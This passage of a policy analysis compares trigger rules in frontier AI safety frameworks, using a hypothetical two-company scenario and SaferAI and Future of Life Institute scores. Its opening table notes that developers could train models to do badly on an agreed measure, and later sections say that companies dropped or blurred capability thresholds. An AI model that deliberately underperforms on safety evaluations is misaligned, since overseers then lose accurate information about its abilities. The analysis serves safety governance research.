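| Act on own evaluations | Slow: month 5 | High if Larch publishes the test and the score that counts | Low, because Larch runs the tests | Larch can test half-heartedly or rewrite the threshold |
| Prepare when a rival jumps | Fast: month 1 | Medium, because people may disagree about what counts as a jump | Medium: Alder's release is public, but Larch's preparations are not | Alder can exaggerate, which costs Larch 1 |
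| Pause when a rival jumps | Fast: month 1 | Medium, for the same reason | Medium: inspectors would have to confirm that Larch has stopped training | Alder can exaggerate, which costs Larch 9 |
| Delay only if rivals have strong safeguards | Slow: month 5 or never | Low, because it depends on both companies | Very low, because Alder keeps many safeguards secret | Larch can decide that it lacks evidence about Alder |
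| Stop at a shared limit | Potentially fastest: before month 0 | High for the limit, lower for the milestone | Low without inspectors at every developer | Developers can train their models to do badly on the agreed measure |

Alder's incentives explain the difference between preparing and pausing in the last column. If Larch has promised to pause, Alder can stop its main competitor for four months with a misleading press release. If Larch has promised only to prepare, Alder gains almost nothing by exaggerating, and Larch gets some safeguards it might need later.

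A rule that requires Larch to prepare has a different weakness: Larch could hire two people and count that as preparation. A serious rule would name a result and a deadline that an auditor could check. For example, it could require Larch's filters to pass the 200-hour outside test from its original rule within four months of a rival's capability jump.

### What the calculation leaves out

As the leading developer, Alder has no rival to react to and must rely on testing its own model. If every company relied on external triggers, the first dangerous model would reach the public without setting off any of them. Larch's early warning also depends on Alder, or someone testing Alder's model, recognising the danger and saying so. A leader's own evaluations therefore help trailing companies as well as the leader.

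The leader may also keep a strong model secret. Suppose Alder uses its model internally and Larch learns of it only in month 4. The safeguards are then ready in month 8, and preparing costs 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6, not much less than waiting. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Outside testing may not shorten this delay. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, and it finished them only after a period of broad internal use.

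Preparing can be worthwhile even though Alder's claims may be false. This example assumes a 60% chance that Larch's model is dangerous if a claim is true, and no chance if it is false. If only a third of such claims are true, the overall chance is 20%, well above the 11% threshold at which preparing is better than waiting. Preparing stops being worthwhile only if fewer than about 19% of the claims are true.

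Safeguards built early may also not suit the model Larch eventually builds. If Larch had to redo half the work in month 5, it would need a two-month pause. Assuming no extra building cost, the total would again be 3.4, still less than the total for waiting.

The most serious omission is the harm a dangerous model could do. Without it, Larch's lowest-cost choice is to ignore the danger, which costs nothing. The calculation can therefore compare ways of keeping a promise but can't show whether the promise is worth making. Adding harm also changes the comparison. Suppose Larch's test misses a dangerous model one time in four, and releasing such a model without safeguards does 100 units of damage. The expected cost of waiting rises to 0.6 × (0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 100), or about 19. The cost of preparing early stays at 1 if Larch applies the safeguards whatever its test shows and the safeguards work.

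### How specific real triggers are

In the scenario, Larch knows when its model has become dangerous and when its safeguards are good enough. Real frameworks rarely define either point so clearly. The most detailed evidence is in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study of twelve companies by the research organisation SaferAI. SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the company's framework did not mention it to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

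Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. G42's score should be treated with some caution because SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company could score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well for promises it doesn't keep. They deliberately set a demanding standard, which makes the scores on individual criteria more informative than the totals. Five of the criteria bear directly on triggers.

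| What the framework should contain | Best score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical threshold for each risk | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) | 8 of 12 |
| Monitoring of changes in risk outside the company | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |
| A schedule for repeating tests | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| A rule to halt work until safeguards are good enough | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) | 3 of 12 |
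| A numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic's scores describe the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

The weak scores for safeguard standards matter because such a standard could serve as the exit condition for a pause. No company had set a standard such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. If Larch's executives had to judge when the safeguards were good enough, they might end the pause after two months or after eight. The expected cost of acting on Larch's own evaluations would then be between 3 and 10.2, instead of 5.4.

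Triggers based on a developer's own model are also weaker when the developer has no set testing schedule. Larch can act in month 5 only if it tests its model then. If it waited until month 7, it would have had a dangerous model for two months without knowing. OpenAI scored 0% for its testing schedule, despite scoring 90% for its methods of bringing out a model's full abilities.

The frameworks contained even less that could serve as an external trigger. Google DeepMind earned its 50% partly for tracking its own progress in speeding up AI research, which gives it no information about a competitor's model. The criterion covers matters such as the growing use of AI in cyberattacks, so a company could score 100% without any rule about rivals' releases.

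All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company that wants to react to a rival may therefore learn only what the rival has allowed its evaluators to publish. All twelve also scored zero for stating the maximum risk they would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Without such a figure, nobody can show that even a precise threshold is in the right place.

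A numerical threshold doesn't guarantee a predictable response either. In late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. But xAI did not connect these limits to specific safeguards, and it argued that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks found by a benchmark. An outsider who knew that a model's score had crossed a limit still couldn't tell what xAI would do about it.

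Companies can also remove a precise threshold when it becomes inconvenient. SaferAI's researchers point out that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left them out. xAI gave no clear justification for its changes, though that does not prove that Grok 4 was the reason. Google similarly dropped a numerical example from its threshold for accelerating AI research. The earlier version mentioned doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the later one referred only to "historical rates".

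Vague thresholds cause even more trouble when a trigger involves two companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that frameworks often don't specify whether the person using a model to attack a well-defended target is a novice or an expert. Larch might therefore assume a novice and judge Alder's model harmless, while Alder's staff assume an expert and judge it dangerous. Anterola and colleagues add that because companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, a company can justify its pace while claiming that its commitments resemble its competitors'. This is a serious objection to a delay that depends on rivals' safeguards, but it matters less for early preparation, where Larch loses 1 unit instead of 9 if it misjudges Alder's model.

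Newer assessments show only modest improvement. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades from seven experts, who reviewed evidence collected up to early June. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. These grades are not comparable with SaferAI's percentages because the experts chose how to weigh the evidence. Like SaferAI, they found that thresholds were rarely numerical. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

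Meta's framework of April 2026 is more specific in some respects. The Institute's grading sheets show that Meta set numerical cut-offs for some cyber risks, so that a model scoring below the cut-off on a set of simple tasks counts as moderate risk or lower. Meta disclosed no such figures for chemical and biological weapons. It also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models to anticipate risks and decide what safeguards and further tests it needs. If that class includes competitors' models, a jump by one of them could lead Meta to prepare before its own model caught up. That would be close to Larch's cheapest option, although Meta has not promised to start building safeguards when a rival's model crosses a stated threshold.
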